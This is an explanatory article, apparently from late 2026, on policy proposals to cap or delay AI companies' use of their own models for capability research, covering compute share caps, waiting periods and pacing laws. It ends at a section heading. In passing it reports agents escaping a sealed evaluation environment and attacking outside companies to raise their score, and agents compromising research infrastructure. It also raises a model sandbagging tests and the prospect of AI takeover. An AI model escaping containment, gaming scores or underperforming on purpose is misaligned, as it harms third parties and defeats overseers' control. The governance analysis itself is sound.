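# Capping AI companies' internal use of AI instead of stopping it

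## How AI companies use their own models, and what a cap would limit

A cap on internal AI use limits how far an AI company may use its own models for its own work, above all for building better models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run many copies of their models to write code, carry out experiments and monitor training. Some researchers and company leaders worry that this could speed up AI progress until people can no longer understand or control the results. One response is to ban internal use entirely. A cap is milder because it lets the company keep using its models within limits on computing power, number of copies, choice of model or kind of task.

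Most concrete proposals date from the second half of 2026, and most of them limit more than internal use. They cap all capability research, meaning any work that makes models more capable: training, experiments, data production, and the AI assistance that supports these. One reason for this broader scope is technical.

### Training, inference, agents and copies

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the model does its job well. Inference is running a trained model to produce output. Both need AI chips. Compute is the computing power these chips provide, usually measured in chip-hours. A thousand chips running for a day provide 24,000 chip-hours. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies charge for inference by the token.

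AI companies run models for customers, which is called external inference, and for their own purposes, which is called internal inference. Internal uses include running coding agents, testing new models and generating training data. If an OpenAI engineer asks a model to fix a bug, that is internal inference, while the same request from a customer to the same model is external, even though the chips do identical work.

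An agent is a model that uses software tools in a loop. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the result as text, and the model reads the result and writes its next command. This goes on until the task ends or a person steps in. Agents can also start other agents and give them parts of the task.

Because a model's weights are a file, a company can load them onto as many chips as it has, and each copy then works separately. The big difference from hiring is that once a company has trained one good agent, it can put thousands to work the same day if it has enough chips.

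### One research cycle

OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, describes the steps of its research. Researchers design an improvement, write tests to measure it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the ideas that work to a main training run. A failure at any step can delay the whole process. In a hypothetical case, a researcher suspects that a model would handle long programming jobs better if its training data had more examples of mistakes and how to fix them.

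People still do most of the work at the idea stage. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research activity, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the total. This may be changing. OpenAI staff credited humans with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

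Anthropic tried to measure this kind of judgement directly in *When AI builds itself*, which it published in June 2026. Its researchers collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a person had gone off in an unhelpful direction. They showed Claude models each session up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the suggestion with what the person had done. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and its best model of April 2026 won 64%. This sample favours the models because it includes only moments when the person had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

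Next, the researcher in the example needs a script to build the new dataset, changes to the training software, and a test for the skill in question. Writing this code uses a lot of internal inference. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity.

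The researcher then trains some small models with the new data and some without, and compares them. At this stage the chips are mostly doing training, but agents start the runs, monitor them, repair them and tabulate the results. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster. Claude tried one setting after another, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, where a person would normally need two to three days. Agents' skill at this stage is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents at OpenAI succeed at 79% of training-run checks but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software.

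If the idea holds up, the company uses it in the main training run, which agents also monitor. When the run finishes, the company tests the new model by running it, which is inference again. The new model then replaces the old one in the researchers' coding tools, so the next cycle starts with better agents.

AI agents have already carried out most of a small research cycle alone. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, or some $22 an hour. The agents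 designed every experiment, but humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

### Where inference turns into training

In the uses described so far, agents use inference compute, and the training runs they monitor use training compute. The two can't be separated this way in reinforcement learning, a standard method for making models better at long tasks.

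The company takes a task with a checkable result, such as repairing a faulty program so that it passes a set of tests. The model attempts the task many times, generating each attempt token by token through inference, often as an agent with tools. A grading program scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

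In a simple version, the software compares each score with the average for the same task. Suppose two of the model's eight attempts pass and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 in the update, and each failure gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If all eight had failed, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task. Hard tasks therefore need many attempts before the model can learn from them, and each attempt uses inference compute.

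A cap on internal inference alone would also reduce training, because this process trains the model on attempts that inference generates. In an invented example, a company spends 60 chip-hours generating attempts for every 40 it spends adjusting the weights. If a rule halves the inference, the remaining 30 chip-hours of attempts supply enough material for only about 20 chip-hours of adjustment, so training also falls by half. The company could offset some of this loss by training on the same attempts more than once, but only up to a point, because old attempts become a poorer guide to the model's current behavior as its weights change.

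A regulator could avoid this by counting the attempts as training and exempting them. But a company could then get around the cap by attaching a score to its agents' ordinary research work, using the results, and calling the work reinforcement learning.

Training can depend heavily on the software environments in which a company runs its agents. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. (A container is a closed-off software environment where an agent can run commands, for example.) Although OpenAI still had its chips, the compute used for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

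A cap on capability research as a whole puts attempts and weight adjustments under the same limit, so there is no need to tell them apart. It does require a way to separate work that makes models more capable from all other work.

### How much internal use there is now

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026), a report on an expert workshop, described AI systems as "increasingly integral parts of the research pipeline" at leading companies, though few figures were available at the time. The companies have since published many.

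The most recent figures come from a second OpenAI report, *Research acceleration*, published on November 18, 2026. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. As The Rundown AI pointed out, the mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

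| OpenAI's research organisation | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI use by the median researcher, per day at list prices | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Agent working time per human workday, in eight-hour days | 3.1 | 5.7 |

The heaviest users spend far more than the median researcher. In August the researcher at the 90th percentile was spending more than $7,000 a day, and Udinmwen put the top figure in November at $23,000. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said hypothetically that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. The same researchers complained of "AI slop" and of the agents' poor research judgement.

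In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Tasks are weighted by the human working time they would take, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. The 26% is a share of all the work, so it cannot be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on tasks that people chose to delegate. Neither figure shows whether AI use has sped up progress, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that improvement on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times its historical rate.

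These figures don't show what share of OpenAI's chips internal inference occupies, which anyone designing a cap would need to know. They are also hard to convert into chip-hours, because list prices reflect what a customer would pay rather than what the inference costs OpenAI, and hours of agent time depend on how fast the model runs. Anthropic has proposed that companies publish measurements of compute allocation, the share of work led by AI, and the oversight of agents.

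### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, which then do the same. In its full form, the process needs no human involvement. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the field had not reached that point and might never reach it. An intelligence explosion is the rapid acceleration of AI progress that recursive self-improvement could drive. For example, if the first generation of models takes 12 months to build and each generation halves the time needed for the next, the total time (12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 months and so on) never exceeds 24 months, however many generations there are. If each generation cuts the time by only a twentieth, the total approaches 240 months, which is too slow to call an explosion.

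How much AI speeds up research depends on bottlenecks. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a process that has not sped up limits the speed of the whole. If agents did 90% of research work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at the old pace, research would go only ten times faster. Human code review already became a bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was producing so much code. The company expects that under full recursive self-improvement, the pace would depend entirely on the supply of compute and the discovery of more efficient ways to use it. That expectation is a large part of why proposals to slow the process start with compute.

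### How the question became practical

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They got onto the internet and attacked systems at no fewer than two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

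A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". "Pacing" has since become the usual word for deliberately controlling how fast the most capable AI advances, without necessarily halting it. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included senior executives. Willison (2026) soon reported a count of 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. In the letter, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted, the signers wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities outrunning people's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and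 that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They asked the US government to help build those tools.

The letter asked for an option. It named no cap or date, which probably helped it gather signatures. OpenAI as a company endorsed the aim in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Calls to use the option came in September. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Pachocki had published a post asking companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory. The same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he heads, to a first step. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the July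 break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps. First, companies admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". They will need government support for this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

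Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but that an extra year or two of alignment work today could greatly reduce the risk. His case depends on companies using the time well and still having capable models to study. A cap on internal use suits that better than a ban would.

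The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposed a more mechanical version of pacing. The proposal would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, its chips would keep running, but incentives would push it to move compute and talent from that research to other uses, such as serving customers and developing applications.

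### What a limit can act on

A rule-maker who wants less than a full stop has four things to work with.

| What the rule limits | Typical form | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | A maximum share of the company's compute for capability research (share cap), or a fixed amount (absolute cap) | Spend the allowance on any model and any task |
| Copies | A maximum number of copies of a model running at once (copy cap) | Choose the tasks, and run each copy faster |
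| Models | A minimum wait before a new model may do capability research (waiting period), such as Anthropic's 14 days | Use older models without limit |
| Tasks | A ban on AI in certain work, such as capability research | Use any model at any scale for everything else |
| Full stop | No internal use of AI at all | Serve customers, and do research by hand |

The two forms of compute cap have different effects as a company grows. A company that doubles its stock of chips could double its capability research under a 15% share cap, but not under an absolute cap. The scope of a full stop is also unclear. If the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning count as internal use, a full stop would end that kind of training too.

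The right-hand column matters because companies will use whatever a rule still allows. OpenAI has published a small example. On August 7, 2026, after early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the company restricted the model to higher-security research environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss because those models had started with more chips. OpenAI concluded that compute under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". Total compute in the workloads OpenAI examined hardly changed, though this was one week at one company, and the restriction was a security measure rather than a cap.

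## The case for capping the share of compute spent on capability research

OpenAI's August figures showed that when chips are barred from one kind of work, companies soon use them for another. Advocates of a share cap want a rule on how companies reuse those chips. A company would keep all its hardware and run it at full load, but it would have to use most of the compute for purposes other than making models more capable.

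The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, has worked on this idea the longest. Its *How to pace the US frontier* came out in August 2026, about a week after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. The group wrote it in a few days and called it tentative. It lists four options, ranging from a temporary pause to a legal limit on the risk each company may run per month. One of the four, a set of minimum compute allocations, became the basis for the group's later work.

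### Two floors that leave 5%

Under the August proposal, an AI company would have to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for capability research. A company with 100,000 chips could use up to 5,000 of them to build its next model. The percentages are only examples, and the group expects a regulator to adjust them.

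The customer floor causes most of the slowdown. It also makes the rule bearable for companies, because they earn their money by serving customers. But a company could get around it by arranging for an outside firm to generate training data on its models as a paying customer, then buying the data. It could also train on records of its customers' activity. Either way, the compute would count toward the 70% while helping to build the next model. AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on anything that comes from serving customers.

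The safety floor exists because a company with spare chips would otherwise have little reason to give them to safety researchers instead of customers. Some safety research needs a lot of compute, for experiments or for running the monitors that watch other models at work. A company could also meet the floor by donating compute to outside non-profits. It would have to publish how it used the rest, mainly so that nobody has to decide whether each project is safety research. The floor would start at about 5%, low enough that the group could accept companies misusing all of it, and would rise toward 25% if the arrangement worked.

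Even honest safety research helps capabilities. For instance, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better coding agent. AI Futures Project expects most research to advance both safety and capabilities. When it modelled the effect of the floors, it assumed that the 25% of compute spent on safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent directly on capability research, or one-fifth as much per unit of compute. The effective allowance for capability research is then 10%, the same as if the company gave 90% to customers and did no separate safety work. The group chose the one-fifth figure without measuring anything. Had it assumed one half instead, the effective allowance would be 17.5%.

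It might be better to take the compute for safety research from customers than from capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) built an economic model of a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers, to study which of the other two should give up chips for more safety work. Taking chips from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also delays the better services that customers would get from better models. In the baseline case, the chance of catastrophe was 75% at full speed. Taking chips from customers, mostly early on, cut it to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered it by at most one more percentage point.

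On those numbers, the safety floor is worth having and the cap adds almost nothing. But the regulator in Gan's model must meet a deadline for every capability milestone, which limits how deep a cut the model can include. Someone who starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe is also unlikely to accept 51%.

AI Futures Project is confident that heavy limits should be in force by the time AI reaches a milestone it calls Automated Coder, when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone run from 2027 to 2030. Some members think slowing down hard before then would be clearly good, while others think it would be neutral or slightly good. All of them want to start trials immediately, for example with a safety minimum of 5% to 20%, so that companies and auditors get some practice.

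### One ceiling in place of the floors

In November the group simplified its proposal. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of compute that goes to capability research and letting each company divide the rest as it chooses.

To know what share of its compute goes to capability research, a company has to sort every chip-hour by purpose. Compute for serving customers covers everything that runs through its websites, apps and programming interfaces. Safeguard classifiers, the models that check for misuse, are a separate category. Research counts as capability research unless it has minimal effect on capabilities. Idle compute includes spare chips, chips that are down, and new racks not yet in use.

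Larsen and Dean classify internal inference by purpose, so it has no separate category in the totals. It counts as capability compute when an agent writes code for a new training method, but not when the same agent runs a safety test with no significant benefit to capabilities.

Larsen and Dean illustrate the idea with two allocations for an imaginary company.

| Use of compute | Without a cap | With a cap |
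|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the output later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The figures in both columns are examples, not data from any company. Capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19%. The original web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives 66% and 20%, apparently because it includes the customer inference that feeds back into training. The 1% in the table is the difference between the 20% and the 19%. This proposal is less strict than the August one, which would have banned training on customer data. A company may train on that data, but the compute counts against its allowance.

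Of the 46 percentage points that the cap frees, customers get 32, and the classifiers and non-capability research get 7 each. The cap doesn't require that split. The drawback of dropping the safety floor is that a company could give all 46 points to customers and leave its safety research where it was. Even in the illustration, non-capability research gets less than half of the 25% that the August proposal reserved for safety.

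The 20% figure is one setting on the proposal's slider, which runs from faster to slower. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by roughly a year. If the total includes idle chips, as it does in their examples, the cap allows a slightly larger share of the chips in use. With 7% of chips idle, 15% of all chips is about 16% of those in use.

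A ceiling depends much more than the floors did on the definition of capability research. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and admit that there are many edge cases. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, say that cutting the compute covered by the definition must slow AI progress substantially, even after companies have renamed and rearranged their projects to escape it. They also say that reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition.

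Counting everything an AI company does would meet all of these requirements. Westover and Sheffield want to count less, because they think companies should be able to spend the remaining compute on safety, and because customers' access to the models spreads both power and knowledge of what AI can do. In doubtful cases, they would rather count a harmless project than miss one that speeds up progress, but they ignore activities that use very little compute. Ignoring them assumes that a project using little compute can't matter much, which is more plausible for big experiments than for a clever idea.

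### Why ration compute and not something else

Larsen and Dean argue that a rule slows AI developers either by giving them less of some input or by making them use their inputs less efficiently. The inputs are compute, for training and for experiments, and labour, which is now partly human and partly automated. Lifland (2026) writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that, of the possible limits on inputs, the group is "most excited about" a cap on research compute.

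One attraction of this cap is that compute is countable. Chips are physical objects, and someone pays for every hour they run. Different chips do different amounts of work per hour, so a company would convert them to a common unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. A blogger from outside the group, writing as felipecalerof, made the same argument in June 2026 in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, noting that companies already have to track their compute carefully for their own purposes. A regulator could start from those records and check them roughly by subtracting the compute a company uses for customers from its total. Anthropic already publishes a snapshot of its compute allocation, and says it would expect the numbers to shift if companies coordinated on pacing.

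Compute hours are easy to count, but deciding what each hour was for takes judgement. Advocates of a cap would therefore have independent auditors check the companies' classifications.

A limit on large training runs would be simpler than a cap on all capability research, but the broader cap would slow progress in methods as well as models. felipecalerof cites an estimate that the final training run uses only about a tenth of a company's total research compute, though the figure comes from one company in one year. Most of the rest goes to experiments and data, which produce much of the progress in methods. Lifland warns that if a rule delays only the training runs, better methods pile up unused. The first run after the delay could then bring a sudden jump in capabilities, and other companies or foreign governments could steal the methods in the meantime.

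A cap works only if the amount of compute limits how fast research goes. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives some reason to think it does. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration of Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli points out that when a company's researchers become more productive, the company will also want to buy them more compute for experiments. After accounting for that extra compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI was responsible for less than half of the acceleration. If so, much of the acceleration came from compute, which a cap would limit directly.

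A share cap differs most from switching chips off in its financial effect. In the illustration, the compute available for customers grows to about 2.7 times its previous level. The company keeps earning from hardware it has already paid for, and customers get more of the AI that already exists. How much the extra compute would earn depends on demand. felipecalerof describes the industry as already short of compute, which suggests that customers would buy a lot more of it, though probably at lower prices. This is a drawback for anyone who wants a slowdown, because revenue pays for new chips, and the amount of research compute a share cap allows grows with the company's total stock. A regulator who wanted to hold research compute steady while a company doubled its stock would have to halve the percentage.

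A regulator can easily adjust a cap that is set as a percentage. AI Futures Project wants the government to measure the capabilities of companies' best models, including unreleased ones, and to tighten or relax the cap according to the results. It suggests using a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests added so that companies can't train for them.

felipecalerof makes a more general argument for a brake with many settings. Time is most valuable when AI is close to being dangerous, since researchers can then study something like the real problem and use capable models to help. But nobody knows in advance when that will be. A six-month pause that comes too early uses up its six months while there is little to learn. Chips and methods improve in the meantime, so progress is faster than usual once the pause ends, and the dangerous stretch may go by even more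 quickly than it would have without a pause. A limit that lets capabilities rise slowly throughout avoids having to guess the date.

### The same percentage for every company

AI Futures Project also likes the bluntness of a compute rule. If officials had to judge how risky each company was, a hostile government could use that judgement to punish a company it disliked, or a friendly one could excuse a company that had paid for the favour. A single percentage for every company leaves much less to dispute. A company might still bribe an official to ignore prohibited research, but the group thinks this corruption would be easier to catch, because the company is either over the limit or under it.

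A share cap also leaves the companies in roughly the same order. At 15%, a company with a million chips may use 150,000 for capability research and a rival with 200,000 may use 30,000, so the larger company keeps its five-to-one advantage. felipecalerof instead proposes an absolute cap on each company's yearly research compute, with a tax that rises steeply as a company approaches the cap and a separate limit on single training runs. felipecalerof concedes that an absolute cap holds back only the leaders and lets the others catch up, which could make some risks worse. An absolute cap also gives companies a reason to split up, since each part would get a fresh allowance. Splitting gains nothing under a share cap, because 15% of each half adds up to 15% of the whole.

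The same percentage cap would burden some companies more than others. A company that already spends most of its compute on customers would hardly notice a 15% cap, while one that spends two thirds of it on research would have to reorganise completely. A young company with no product would have serious trouble meeting the August floors, since it would have no customers to serve with 70% of its chips. The November ceiling would be easier for such a company to meet, because it could use the chips for safety research or rent them out.

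### A stopgap, by its authors' own account

Larsen and Dean call the year that a cap might gain "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to put a more durable regime in place. One candidate is an international agreement called Plan S. The other is Plan A, which AI Futures Project described in a long scenario, *AI 2040*, where the American and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends this course and thinks it plausible enough to aim for, but doesn't predict it.

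Competition from China is one reason a national cap can't last. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months. It estimates that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of their progress comes from copying American models and methods. So a domestic cap would also slow China somewhat, and the United States could lift it if China came too close. But the group thinks domestic limits can gain "at most a year or so" of extra time.

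A cap set at a constant percentage also gains less time at the stage where it is needed most, as AI Futures Project admitted in August. If a cap makes all research three times slower, an early stage that would have lasted six months takes eighteen, a gain of a year. A later stage that would have lasted one month takes three, a gain of only two months. The later stage is more dangerous, and it is when AI systems could help most with safety research. A regulator could tighten the cap as capabilities rise, but would have to do it quickly. It could also add a waiting period for new models. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026, posting as elifland and romeo) rate a cap as about as good as such a delay or slightly better. Ideally they would have both, with the cap slowing things down immediately and the delay contributing more later.

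In August the group thought that the ideal system would limit risk directly rather than through proxies like compute, with outside assessors estimating the danger at each company. By December it was defending caps against a related idea from Amodei, whose second essay on pacing favoured blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) said he thought compute caps were more promising. His first choice, though, was to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks that making the risk very small will take many years.

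### Moving resources only after a threshold

Lifland calls a cap unconditional if it applies whatever the evidence shows, for example a 10% limit for as long as rapid progress lasts. The IFP proposal is conditional, since no compute or talent would move until automated research crosses a threshold for severe risk, and crossing it would only "trigger consideration" of moving them. The freed resources could go toward serving customers, building applications, or making further automation safer, by improving the models or by strengthening society's defences against attacks that use AI.

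IFP wants the plan ready, but does not argue that the situation already justifies such a move. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the US Department of Commerce, would consult the companies and others, then write guidelines. These would set the thresholds, the division of resources between capability research and safety, and the process for shifting resources without ruining the companies commercially. Under this version, AI might still improve much faster than it does today, since IFP's main worry is a run of dangerous jumps that come too quickly for anyone to prepare.

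IFP's criteria for a good policy show where it disagrees with AI Futures Project. IFP wants policy to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to sacrifice little if the danger never appears. A 15% cap fails both criteria because it limits harmless capability research along with the dangerous kind and slows the companies' progress from the first day. If only the United States adopted it, the cap would also put the more cautious country at a disadvantage, which IFP wants to avoid. The criterion the cap clearly meets is that policy should not slow the spread of existing AI.

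Even people who doubt there will be an intelligence explosion can accept a threshold, since they expect it never to be triggered. When IFP wrote, the evidence of acceleration was mixed. Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend than their predecessors, while the research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration in its independent tests.

If governments wait for a warning before they act, it may come too late. AI Futures Project argues that by the time everyone agrees AI has passed a milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones, and that a government planning to act later may change its mind. IFP raises a similar worry, asking how long policymakers would have to decide if progress stays exponential, but it gives no estimate. A cap already in force would at least give policymakers more time to decide.

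felipecalerof would also wait for evidence of danger before imposing limits. But once the cap was in force, a company could win a larger allowance by getting a safety case approved, which is a structured argument that it can manage faster progress safely. From then on the company would have to show that speeding up was safe, and the government would no longer have to prove that it was dangerous.

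## The case for limiting which models may do AI research

A share cap limits how much capability research a company does, whichever models do the work. A regulator could instead limit which models may do the research, without limiting the amount. A company could sell a new model, test it and study its safety as soon as it was finished, but would have to wait a set time before letting it work on its successor. In the meantime, researchers could keep using older models and run as many copies as they had chips for.

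The ban has to cover more than coding, because a new model could also help train its successor by writing training examples or by grading the successor's attempts during reinforcement learning. A company might also keep training a model that has completed its waiting period and claim that the improved version doesn't need a new one. To prevent that, a regulator would have to restart the waiting period after every significant update.

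### How a wait slows the loop

Recursive self-improvement accelerates because companies immediately use each new model to build the next one. In a hypothetical example, each model does AI research twice as fast as the one before. A company finishes Model 1 on January 1, 2027, and Model 1 can build Model 2 in six months. Model 2 can then build Model 3 in three months, whereas Model 1 would need six.

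| | No rule | Three-month wait | Nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company finishes Model 1 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Model 1 may start research | January 1, 2027 | April 1, 2027 | October 1, 2027 |
| Company finishes Model 2 | July 1, 2027 | mid-August 2027 | mid-November 2027 |
| Model 2 may start research | July 1, 2027 | mid-November 2027 | mid-August 2028 |
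| Company finishes Model 3 | October 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | mid-May 2028 |

With a three-month wait, Model 1's predecessor does the first quarter of the work on Model 2. Model 1 takes over on April 1 and does the rest in four and a half months. In the next round, Model 1 does half the work on Model 3 before the company may use Model 2. Model 3 comes only three months late, though the two waits total six months, because research continues at half speed during them.

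A nine-month wait delays the handover and also prevents Model 2 from helping to build its successor. The company finishes Model 3 in May 2028, three months before Model 2 may do any research.

If the time between model generations kept halving and no rule intervened, every later generation would arrive before January 1, 2028. Requiring new models to wait a fixed time, of any length, before doing research would prevent this. With a three-month wait, only models that existed at the start of a three-month period could do research during it, and they would work at a limited speed. Progress could still accelerate from one period to the next, and could still be very fast.

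### From nine months to fourteen days

The longest proposed wait is nine months, which the AI Futures Project listed in its August proposal as an alternative to its compute floors. Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research. The number is a best guess, but it would restrict companies substantially. In November 2026, it would have limited Anthropic to models it had finished by February, when Claude led under 1% of the company's research and development work, compared with 26% by August.

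The group also considered a capability ceiling, under which no model above a certain score on a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index could do AI research, however old it was. This is more complicated to run than an age limit. A company knows the day it finished training a model, but a score depends on tests, and the company could train the model to do badly on them. An age limit also loosens over time as models become old enough to qualify, while a fixed ceiling would stop a company's research agents from getting better once they reached it. The AI Futures Project thinks a single country could hold such a ceiling constant only if the ceiling were fairly high.

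On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a much shorter wait as part of an outline for a federal law. The law would rest on five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test and audit frontier models.
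3. Companies admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents "full" recursive self-improvement.
5. The government paces the frontier with capability thresholds. A company may not train or deploy a model that crosses one without matching gains in safety and security.

Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The government could also block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

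Amodei proposes the waiting period to carry out the fourth principle. He argues that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree, though people treat it as all or nothing. AI companies have for years used models to make the calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters data, which he considers unremarkable. He thinks models may soon be capable of full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement or understanding, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it. The law would draw a line between these extremes by barring a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" from improving future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. An agency could later lengthen the period substantially.

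A wait is an odd way to draw that line, because it doesn't affect how much of the work people do. On day 91 a company could hand the whole research process to the model without violating the fourth principle. The wait limits how fast the loop runs, but the other principles would have to require that people stay in it.

A company could also exploit the phrase "significantly greater" by improving its models in ten small steps, none of them significant on its own, so that it never has to wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through the full waiting period. The nine-month rule doesn't have this problem because it applies to every model.

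As a first step, Anthropic has pledged that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work may still use it during that time, according to Parekh. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, pointed out that the pledge came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The company was also under pressure from former allies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

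The exemption for safety work makes sense because researchers can't make a model safe without studying it, but it is also the obvious loophole. Much safety research makes models more capable, and a new model working on safety full time might well find a better training method. The AI Futures Project would like exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies abused them. It also suggests limiting safety research to a set amount of compute and requiring the company to publish the results. Rivals would then get any capability gains too, which would remove most of the reason to cheat.

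### What a wait does better than a compute cap

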